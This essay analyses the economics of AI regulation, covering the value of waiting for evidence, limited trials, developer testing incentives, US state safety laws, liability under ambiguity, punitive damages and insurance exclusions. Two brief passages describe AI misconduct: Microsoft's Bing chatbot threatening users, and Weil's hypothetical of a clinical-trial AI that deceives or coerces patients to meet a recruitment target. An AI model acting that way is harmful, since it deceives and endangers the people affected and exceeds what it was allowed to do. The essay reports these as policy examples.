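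Under such an agreement, each side would need a way to check the other. The group thinks auditors with employee-level access, protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties would probably be enough within one country. Between countries, it wants devices that monitor data centres directly and a way to deal with "dark compute", computing power that a government hasn't declared. The agreement would also have to be hard to leave, because if chips pile up unused while it lasts, either side could develop AI extremely fast once it ends.

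Little of this exists. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

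Even a willing government can enforce only a limit it can measure. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with the computing power set aside for safety, so that any capability gains they make with it also help their competitors.

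The rules that are easiest to check give the weakest guarantee about risk. Compute floors set the pace of development regardless of what safety research achieves, so the risk varies with the research. When Gan applied them to ten sets of assumptions about safety research, they lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5.4 points, because companies spend longer with each dangerous model. In that case, the rule that makes companies use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points.

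A risk cap avoids this problem only if somebody can measure the risk. The AI Futures Project would average estimates from several outside assessors, and it expects companies to press them for low figures. The cap would require a numerical estimate of risk, and the project notes that METR's existing assessment of AI companies does not contain one.

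## Bans and waiting for evidence

A regulator that can't yet measure the danger of an AI system can refuse permission for now and decide later. People lose whatever good the system would have done in the meantime, but the regulator keeps the option of banning it, which it would lose once the system had spread too far for anyone to withdraw.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to value keeping a choice open when a project would permanently destroy a natural site. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Suppose an authority could flood a valley for a dam, and will know much more about the valley's wildlife in ten years. If it compares only its present estimates of costs and benefits, it will flood the valley too readily, because it ignores how it could use the later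 knowledge if the valley were still there. Economists call the value it leaves out the quasi-option value. The argument holds even if the authority is not averse to risk or ambiguity.

The running example shows how large this value can be. Suppose the developer plans to publish its system for anyone to download, which it could never undo. Waiting a year would shrink every later gain and loss by a tenth. At a 20% probability of danger, the best immediate choice is staged release, worth $16 billion. If a study during the year would settle whether the system is safe, the developer could then release a safe system without safeguards, gaining $90 billion, or decline to release a dangerous one. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 90 = $72 billion on average, $56 billion more than staged release now. If the developer would learn nothing during the year, it would choose staged release a year late,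 worth $14.4 billion, and lose $1.6 billion by waiting.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, with results in billions of dollars. It also includes a weak study, which all of the safe systems and half of the dangerous ones pass.

| Probability of danger | Best choice now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait for the weak study | Wait for the conclusive study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
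| 1% | 89 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| 20% | 16 | 14.4 | 32.4 | 72 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 54 |

Waiting for the conclusive study is the best choice at every probability in the wide range, though only by a small margin at 1%. The developer can therefore decide to wait without settling on a probability. It can't do this with the weak study, because waiting loses $4.4 billion at 1% and gains $16.4 billion at 20%.

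Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of the information with the net benefit of waiting. They define the quasi-option value as

V = (value of holding back when information will arrive) − (value of holding back when it will not).

The value of information is never negative, because nobody has to act on it. For the weak study at 1%, it is $84.6 billion − $80.1 billion = $4.5 billion. Waiting costs more than that, so releasing at once is still better. An irreversible step can therefore be right even when better evidence is coming.

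The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that the reasoning still applies when nobody knows the probabilities, because waiting may reveal them. If nothing can reveal them, waiting gains nothing. The chapter also points out that a government that postpones climate action avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the warming continues and may be irreversible too. Similarly, a government that waits before regulating AI avoids writing a bad law, but companies go on releasing systems. Legislators can usually repeal a law, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so this tends to favour delaying releases over delaying rules. The argument is weaker for a system that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off.

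Few researchers have measured quasi-option values. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which the value was positive but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. A regulator could easily spend too much effort on the value of waiting and too little on estimating the benefits and harms.

### Learning by waiting or by using

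All these calculations assume that information arrives while the developer holds back. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases in which people learn only by going ahead. An oil company can't find out whether there is oil under the seabed without drilling, but biologists can study a forest's plants for medicines without cutting the forest down. If only development yields information, the case for some development becomes stronger. Economists who study AI disagree about which case AI resembles.

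Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, the disaster comes at a random time, and some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely:

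dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where μ is the probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the rate at which the harm would appear. In their example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if there is going to be one. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, industries should therefore adopt the technology one after another, beginning with those where it could do the least damage. They assume that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output and that half of the industries using the technology can't stop using it. If it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the first industries would switch after about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the first would switch after about 9 years, but full adoption should take almost 60. Full adoption takes longer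 in the faster case because the technology's potential damage grows with its abilities, and when future output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

These figures are illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, and they assumed the 20 years. A more basic weakness is that the model has only one technology, with one unknown fact about it. Each generation of AI may bring new dangers, so ten years without a disaster from old models would be much weaker evidence about the next generation than the formula implies.

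Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, challenges the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. (Joshua Gans, a Toronto economist, is not the Gan who modelled safety research and computing power.) If people discover harms only through use, then wider use reveals them sooner. Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and compares both with a world in which nobody learns anything:

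| Source of information | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI based on current estimates, and a pessimist is one who would not. A pessimist may still adopt some AI to learn whether adopting more would be safe.

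Learning by use can matter a great deal if the developer can withdraw the system. In one version of the running example, the first half of the system's life shows for certain whether it is dangerous. Under staged release, a safe system earns $35 billion in that half and a dangerous one loses $100 billion. The developer then removes the safeguards from a safe system, which earns $50 billion in the second half, or withdraws a dangerous one. If p is the probability of danger, the average result in billions of dollars is 85 − 185p, which stays above zero until p reaches about 46%. Without the chance to learn and withdraw, staged release stops being worthwhile at about 26%. A developer that could do both would have no reason to refuse release at any probability in the wide range.

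Gans thinks laboratory tests work when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. These tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people react. In schools, for example, generative AI might at first make assessment harder and discourage pupils, then later help them by providing personal teaching. A short trial could miss that later effect.

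But learning by use works only if somebody notices the harm, it can be undone, and people survive it. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh argues that when the worst outcome is terminal, uncertainty is a reason to spend more on prevention, "because there is no chance to learn from failure and try again". The economists' disagreement therefore seems to have different answers for different harms. Nobody should release a model to the public to find out whether it helps people make a pandemic virus, but laboratory tests will reveal little about how chatbots affect the way children learn.

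### Testing on a small group

A regulator can also require a trial with a limited number of users before full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose such a trial when uncertainty is high and immediate full release otherwise. The regulator and the developer see the same results, and the regulator then approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of the hard limit, by contrast, the firm learns privately.

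The chance that a trial with n users produces useful information is

π(n) = (n / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that makes information certain and α, which is below one, sets how quickly further users stop adding much. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The regulator enlarges the trial until the value of a better final decision no longer covers the expected harm from one more user. It has to set the size itself because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society and would choose too large a trial or none at all. Taxes don't solve this problem in their model, because the right tax depends on how optimistic each developer is and the regulator can't observe that.

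When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, giving only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of trial they had in mind, although Anthropic did it voluntarily.

The proposal has two important limits. First, in its model a trial has no purpose if nobody can reverse the release, so the regulator has to approve or forbid the system on what it already knows. That seems too strict for a system that stays on its developer's computers, where a small trial still exposes fewer people than a full release. It is about right for downloadable models, because one leaked copy is enough to make the release irreversible. Second, small trials miss rare harms. If a system leads one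 user in a million to do something catastrophic, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Small trials would also miss harms that appear only when nearly everybody uses a system, such as a flood of false news.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) centres on this "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel.

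The option-value calculation helps with part of this dilemma by comparing the losses from acting too early with the losses from acting too late. But it assumes that somebody will produce the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can keep people from ever getting it, because much of the necessary information belongs to the companies. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Without a rule requiring companies to report the causes of such failures, outside researchers can't learn from them.

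Casper and colleagues give other reasons why the available evidence is skewed in one direction. Researchers study what they can measure, so they find openly racist answers more easily than subtle bias in word choice. There is no data on an unprecedented accident before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights made engineers more willing to overlook warnings. Technology companies also employ or fund a large share of these researchers.

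They then present three quotations without names and invite the reader to guess which are about AI. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that there was too little evidence to act on tobacco, one is from a 1990 paper against action on the climate, and one is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The quotations are strikingly similar, but that doesn't prove the AI sceptics wrong. There was already good evidence in 1965 that smoking causes cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. People can also ask for evidence sincerely. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of people do, but they point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not disclose.

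The two sides may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The article applied its high standard of evidence only to "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues mainly want policies that produce evidence, and they list fifteen goals for these. A government could reasonably require strong evidence before it bans a technology and almost none before it requires companies to report accidents, because a reporting rule places little burden on them and is easy to repeal.

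### What three refusals cost

Researchers have measured the effects of a few actual bans. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected to a recent data leak, the use of personal data for training, and the lack of age checks. In April it listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

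David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Internet searches and use of the Tor network, which hides a user's location, suggested that people quickly found ways round the block. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), examined daily output from more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

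The change between the two papers makes the 50% figure unreliable. The evidence that people evaded the ban matters more for judging the value of waiting. A ban that users can evade within days prevents little harm, and it makes the harm harder to study because the remaining users are trying to hide their use.

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors shows the harm that refusing a technology can do when people can't evade the refusal. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, reactors went offline one by one and stayed offline, and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the 21 largest cities, where about 28% of the population lived. Electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions, by as much as 38%, so the economists could compare how electricity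 use and deaths changed with the price. People used less electricity where it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimate about 1,280 extra deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014, or about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country was affected equally. They conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident, most of whose victims died because of the evacuation.

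Neidell and colleagues measured the harm from the shutdown well, but their estimate leaves out deaths from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel, so it probably understates that harm. It also leaves out whatever the shutdown may have prevented, since nobody knows how likely a second accident was. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Japanese households already depended on nuclear electricity, and the effect of losing it appeared in death records. When a government holds back a new AI system, nobody can count the patients it would have helped.

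In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. New York had also blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, but lifted the block that May.

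After three months it is too early to know the restrictions' effects, and research on AI in classrooms gives little help in predicting them. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban on all uses prevents both the harmful and the possibly helpful ones, at least during school hours.

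Acemoglu and Lensman give ChatGPT in secondary schools as their example of something that may be impossible to remove even after it proves harmful, which is a reason to delay. Gans uses education as an example of an area where laboratory tests can't settle the question, which favours allowing use. The districts could act on both arguments by allowing AI tutors in some randomly chosen schools, keeping the ban in the rest, and comparing results at the end of the year. Pupils would still use chatbots at home, just as Italian programmers kept using them during Italy's ban, so the comparison would measure the effect of the school rule, not of AI as a whole.

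### A question, a study and a date

These cases suggest that a pause is useful only if somebody states the question that will determine whether it ends, runs a study that can answer that question, and sets a date for the decision.

Information has value only if it could change the decision, so a study has to be strong enough to do that. At a 40% probability of danger, waiting for the weak study in the running example gains just $1.8 billion, because a pass barely makes release worthwhile. The study also has to finish in time. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial finished too late, because newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appeared.

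The date matters because the cost of waiting grows. Suppose newer models halve the value of the developer's system every year, and the probability of danger is 20%. Waiting one year for the weak study is worth $18 billion, more than the $16 billion from staged release now, but waiting two years is worth only $9 billion. Even the conclusive study is worth waiting for only if it takes two years or less. An open-ended pause therefore becomes a ban, even if nobody decided to impose one.

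Real pauses often lack at least one of the three. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which Gans quotes, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but no leading developer stopped.

| Pause | Question | How to answer it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
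| Open letter, 2023 | What would make such systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt? | Write shared protocols, with outside audits | Six months or more |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Has OpenAI met the authority's demands? | The authority checks the changes | 30 April 2023 |
| Japan's reactors | Does each plant meet the new standards? | The regulator reviews each plant | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Can people build it safely and keep control of it? | Scientists reach a broad consensus | None |
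| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Is the company satisfied with its safety and security? | The company's own checks | January, or later if not satisfied |

Italy's pause meets the requirements best, but it concerned legal compliance, which an official can check in a few weeks. The open letter specified a minimum length and a task for its pause, but no test of whether the protocols worked. Japan's regulator had a clear question and a method but no deadline, and the first reactor to pass the new standards did not restart until August 2015. The question in the Statement on Superintelligence is the hardest to answer, and the statement does not specify who would do the research.

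A date alone is not enough, because the study may be inconclusive. Whoever orders the pause should therefore say beforehand what they will do after each possible result, including an unclear one. Regulators who dislike ambiguity have a particular reason to do this, since new information can lead them to abandon a plan they thought sensible when they made it. If the result is unclear, the default might be a small trial for a system that its developer can withdraw, and a further pause with a better study and a new date for one that nobody can withdraw.

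## Incentives to test, disclose and take care

A study can settle whether to end a pause only if the people running the study want to know the answer. Developers run most of the tests on their own systems, and they already know what they stand to lose from each result. So a rule that depends on evidence also affects which evidence they look for.

### Why developers avoid tests they might fail

Suppose the probability of danger in the running example is 20%. The developer earns $100 billion from releasing now and $70 billion from staged release, and other people bear any harm. One regulator requires safeguards only after a test has shown danger. Another uses a rule-out threshold, requiring safeguards until the system passes a test. The developer can skip testing, run an easy test that catches half of dangerous systems, or run a strict test that catches 95%. Safe systems pass both tests, and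 any system that passes is released without safeguards. The table gives average results in billions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Developer earns if the regulator needs proof of danger | Developer earns under a rule-out threshold | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 70 | −120 if the regulator needs proof, 16 under the threshold |
| Easy test | 97 | 97 | −40 |
| Strict test | 94.3 | 94.3 | 32 |

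If the regulator needs proof of danger, the developer does best by not testing. The strict test would cost it $5.7 billion on average, although society would gain $152 billion. Under the rule-out threshold, the developer chooses the easy test because it earns $2.7 billion more than with the strict one. Society then loses $40 billion on average, whereas it would gain $16 billion if no test existed and every system had safeguards.

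The regulator can prevent this by accepting a pass only from a test that catches most dangerous systems. A pass on the easy test would leave the safeguards in place, so the developer would switch to the strict test. But the regulator has to know how good each test is, and the developer usually knows this best. An outside evaluator could find out by deliberately training a dangerous model and checking how often the test catches it.

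Developers can also choose which results to report. Suppose each run of a test has an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous system. A developer that runs the test five times on such a system and reports only the best result will report a failure about 3% of the time. A rule that requires testing therefore also needs to require disclosure of every run.

### What the state laws change

Three American states now require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 came first. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the Illinois law's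 yearly independent audit requirement as going beyond the other two laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Required of large developers |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
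| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for developers with revenue above $500 million |

The later Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the revenue threshold comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make it harder for a developer to skip testing, because a company that promises tests in its framework has to run them. But the company writes the framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had run the easy test it promised. In the example, the easy test reduces society's loss from $120 billion to $40 billion, which is still far worse than the result of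 the strict test. Holding companies to their own standards may also discourage ambitious frameworks, since a company that promises less is less likely to fall short.

The fines are too small to affect the choice of test. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, while the developer in the example gains $2.7 billion by choosing the easy test. Publicity might matter more, because customers, insurers and courts can compare companies' frameworks. But New York lets developers redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security, provided they justify the redactions and keep records (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Outsiders may therefore not see some of the information they need to judge a test.

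Incident reports are harder to game, because a developer doesn't choose which accidents happen. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a developer that avoids looking for them may still be found out. But reporting can put careful companies at a disadvantage, because those that monitor their systems closely will find more incidents to report. New York limits this disadvantage by leaving enforcement to the attorney general and giving victims no right to sue under the Act.

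Employees are probably the best protection against hidden results, since they know which tests the company ran and dropped. Illinois will require confidential channels for their concerns and protect those who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and California also protects whistleblowers. It is too early to tell whether these laws change how developers test, because only California's is in force.

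### Liability when the odds are unclear

Courts can encourage care without choosing a test by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. When everybody knows the probability of harm and the company can pay for it, both rules lead the company to take the right amount of care.

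Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, showed that neither rule generally does so when the odds are ambiguous. A pessimistic company takes more care as ambiguity grows, and an optimistic one takes less. Chakravarty and Kelsey, in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extended the analysis to accidents in which victims can take care too. In their model, a company acts as if the probability of an accident were

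q = δα + (1 − δ)π,

where π is its best estimate, δ is how much it doubts that estimate, and α is its pessimism. A company with α at 1 gives all its doubt to the worst case, and one with α at 0 gives it all to the best case.

One of their examples, with dollar amounts added, shows how much this matters. An accident would do $1 billion of damage, and removing a share x of the damage costs x² billion dollars. The right amount of care is then π/2, while a strictly liable company chooses q/2. If π is 10% and δ is 20%, the results are:

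| Company under strict liability | Acts as if the probability were | Share of damage removed | Cost of care | Average damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no doubts | 10% | 5% | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Pessimist | 28% | 14% | $19.6 million | $14 million |
| Optimist | 8% | 4% | $1.6 million | $4 million |

The pessimist spends more on precautions than they save, so society would be better off if the pessimist took none. The optimist's mistake does little harm. This difference is typical of rare accidents, because 20% doubt can lower a 10% probability only to 8% but can raise it to 28%. The comparison assumes that the true probability is 10%. If it were 28%, the pessimist would have chosen exactly the right amount of care.

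Now suppose the company is liable only if it removes less than 5% of the damage. The pessimist removes exactly 5% and avoids liability. The optimist could save $0.9 million by removing slightly less, but it would then expect to pay about $77 million in damages, so it meets the standard too. By Chakravarty and Kelsey's formula, it would fall short only if it gave more than 97% of the weight to the best case. A company's optimism or pessimism therefore affects its care less under negligence. But negligence leaves the loss with the victims, who may then take too much care. For example, a hospital that dislikes ambiguity might refuse a useful AI tool.

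The argument for negligence also depends on courts knowing how much care to require. Chakravarty and Kelsey suggest that courts can learn the odds from similar accidents, but a court judging a new kind of AI system would have none to learn from. If it required too little care, every company would take too little. Negligence does have an advantage when nobody foresaw the harm. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum argue in *Tort Liability and Unawareness* that when a court announces a standard of care, other people learn about the danger.

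Courts cannot set standards for conduct they cannot observe, such as the quality of cement in an oil well or how hard a developer looked for faults. Chakravarty and Kelsey propose that in such cases victims bear losses up to a threshold. If a loss exceeds the threshold, the company would pay for it, plus a fine that goes to the victim. A company that dislikes ambiguity gives the fine extra weight and takes more care. An optimistic company would give the fine less weight.

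The economist Luigi Franzoni treats a dislike of ambiguity as a reasonable attitude and asks who should bear the uncertainty. In Franzoni (2015), *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, the cost of ambiguity to a person is

½ × ambiguity aversion × variance of the person's probability estimates × loss².

A victim's ambiguity cost rises with the square of the loss, so 1,000 people who share a $1 million loss together bear a thousandth of the ambiguity cost that one person would. Franzoni's *Liability law under scientific uncertainty* (2017) therefore favours negligence when harm is spread over a very large number of victims. Strict liability is better when the company minds uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the odds more precisely, which is probably true of a frontier developer and a person its system injures. In a disaster that killed many people, each victim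 would lose everything, so the argument for negligence would not apply.

Disliking ambiguity can lead to more precaution or less. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo (2017), in *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, find that it leads managers to spend too much on precaution. But Franzoni cites work by Alary and colleagues in which people take less care if their precautions are least effective in the scenario they fear most. Likewise, if an AI developer most fears a scenario in which present safety methods fail, it could have less reason to pay for them.

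The most successful developers may be optimists, as Trout expects. In *Efficient liability law*, Franzoni argues that a company more optimistic than its victims about the odds of harm should face strict liability, with damages above the actual loss. Franzoni favors negligence for a company that is more pessimistic than its victims.

### Harms larger than the company

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Lawyers and economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Raising damages beyond what it can pay gives it no more incentive to take care. Suppose an AI system might kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, and its developer is worth $500 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand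 is worth $10 billion to society, but it saves the developer only $500 million on average, because bankruptcy would wipe out any damages beyond the $500 billion it could pay.

There is a small effect in the other direction. If a disaster bankrupts the company, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so that spending costs the owners only if no disaster happens. At a 20% probability of disaster, $1 billion of precautions costs the owners $800 million on average. At one in a thousand, it costs them $999 million, so the effect is negligible for the rare disasters that matter most here.

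Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to hold frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Joint liability would still not fully cover a harm as large as Covid-19. The article cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and five companies worth $1 trillion each could together pay less than a third of that.

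### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They would do so when a company's AI causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for and that suggests a fault capable of causing a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial fails to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer evidently didn't know that its system would behave this way, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done something far worse. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the danger the developer created, on top of compensation.

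In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives each plaintiff's share as

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensation the developer could expect to owe. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

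Suppose the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. N is then $80 billion, which is also the tax that would be due on that chance under a tax on extinction risk. Suppose too that the patients' injuries total $100 million, that one patient's injury accounts for $1 million of this, and that precautions against that injury are as relevant to extinction risk as precautions against the patients' injuries are on average. That patient receives 1% of N, or $800 million, in punitive damages. A patient hurt by an ordinary dosing error would receive much less, because preventing such errors would hardly affect the risk of extinction.

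The developer then gains by reducing the catastrophic risk, even if the number of injured patients stays the same. Halving patient injuries without reducing that risk would save the developer only $50 million in compensation.

American courts might not allow such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process, and the patient's award is 800 times the compensation. Trout objects that the scheme would be unprecedented and would require changes throughout tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples and usually require malice.

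Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators identify ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and whether it would take that path. The jury would base its estimate on what a reasonable developer should have known at the time, and would not raise it merely because a patient was later injured. This is sensible, but it doesn't produce the missing probability. If one expert put the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in ten thousand, the total award could be $80 billion by the first estimate or $8 trillion by the second. Trout expects the awards to be so erratic that companies might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

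The most troubling objection is that developers could learn to avoid small accidents without becoming safer. Suppose a $1 billion filter would prevent every injury like the patients' but leave the risk of extinction unchanged. Nobody would have grounds to sue, so the developer would avoid the $80 billion. Like the developer with the easy test, it would be choosing a test it could pass. Weil concedes the problem and would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective remaining precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court could check this after an accident, but it could not punish a developer whose filter had prevented every accident. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepts that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

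Finally, the developer must be able to pay the punitive damages. By February 2026, Weil was proposing to combine them with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Trout's advance fee would apply to developers that had no small accidents, but officials would need the same estimate of N to set it.

### What AI exclusions do to care

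Insurers can make companies more careful too, but they lose that influence when they exclude AI from their cover. CSIS describes the insurance industry as "regulating by withdrawal". Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of building safety law. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959, and carmakers have long taken its crash-test scores into account in their designs. In the cyber market, underwriters' questionnaires became a standard security checklist. Insurers that exclude AI have no reason to write an equivalent for it.

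The opposing argument is that companies without insurance have more to lose. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a company owns and whether an insurer would have checked on it. Suppose a business using AI has a 3% chance each year of a $1 million claim, and checks costing $10,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%.

| Business | What the checks save it each year | Does it pay for them? |
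|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, worth $2 million | $20,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, worth $300,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Insured, with the same premium either way | Nothing | No |
| Insured, with a premium that reflects inspections | $20,000 | Yes |

When the exclusions spread, few insurers had begun asking how their customers used AI, so most customers were like the business in the third row. Losing that cover should make a wealthier business more careful. The small one still won't pay for the checks, and anybody it injures can now recover at most $300,000 instead of $1 million. Exclusions therefore probably reduce compensation for people injured by small businesses much more than they change how those businesses behave. The inspections in the last row are a loss only if insurers would otherwise have started them.

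Stricter liability might not make up for the missing insurance cover. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it greatly raised their cost of insuring against injury and the gain in safety was worth less than that increase.

Nobody has yet measured how AI exclusions in insurance policies affect the care companies take, and insurers' general record is mixed. Trout notes cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for research, but also cases in which they charged too little in order to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurers to add least to safety where a company's own customers are the victims, because a company that injures its customers tends to lose business anyway, and to add most for catastrophes that hit outsiders.

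The nearest evidence comes from environmental damage. Trout cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins and a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower as strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they do. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. These findings count against relying on uninsured companies to be careful, at least when the companies are small compared with the damage they could do. They are weaker evidence against the exclusions, because a company that cannot pay for the harm has little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it.
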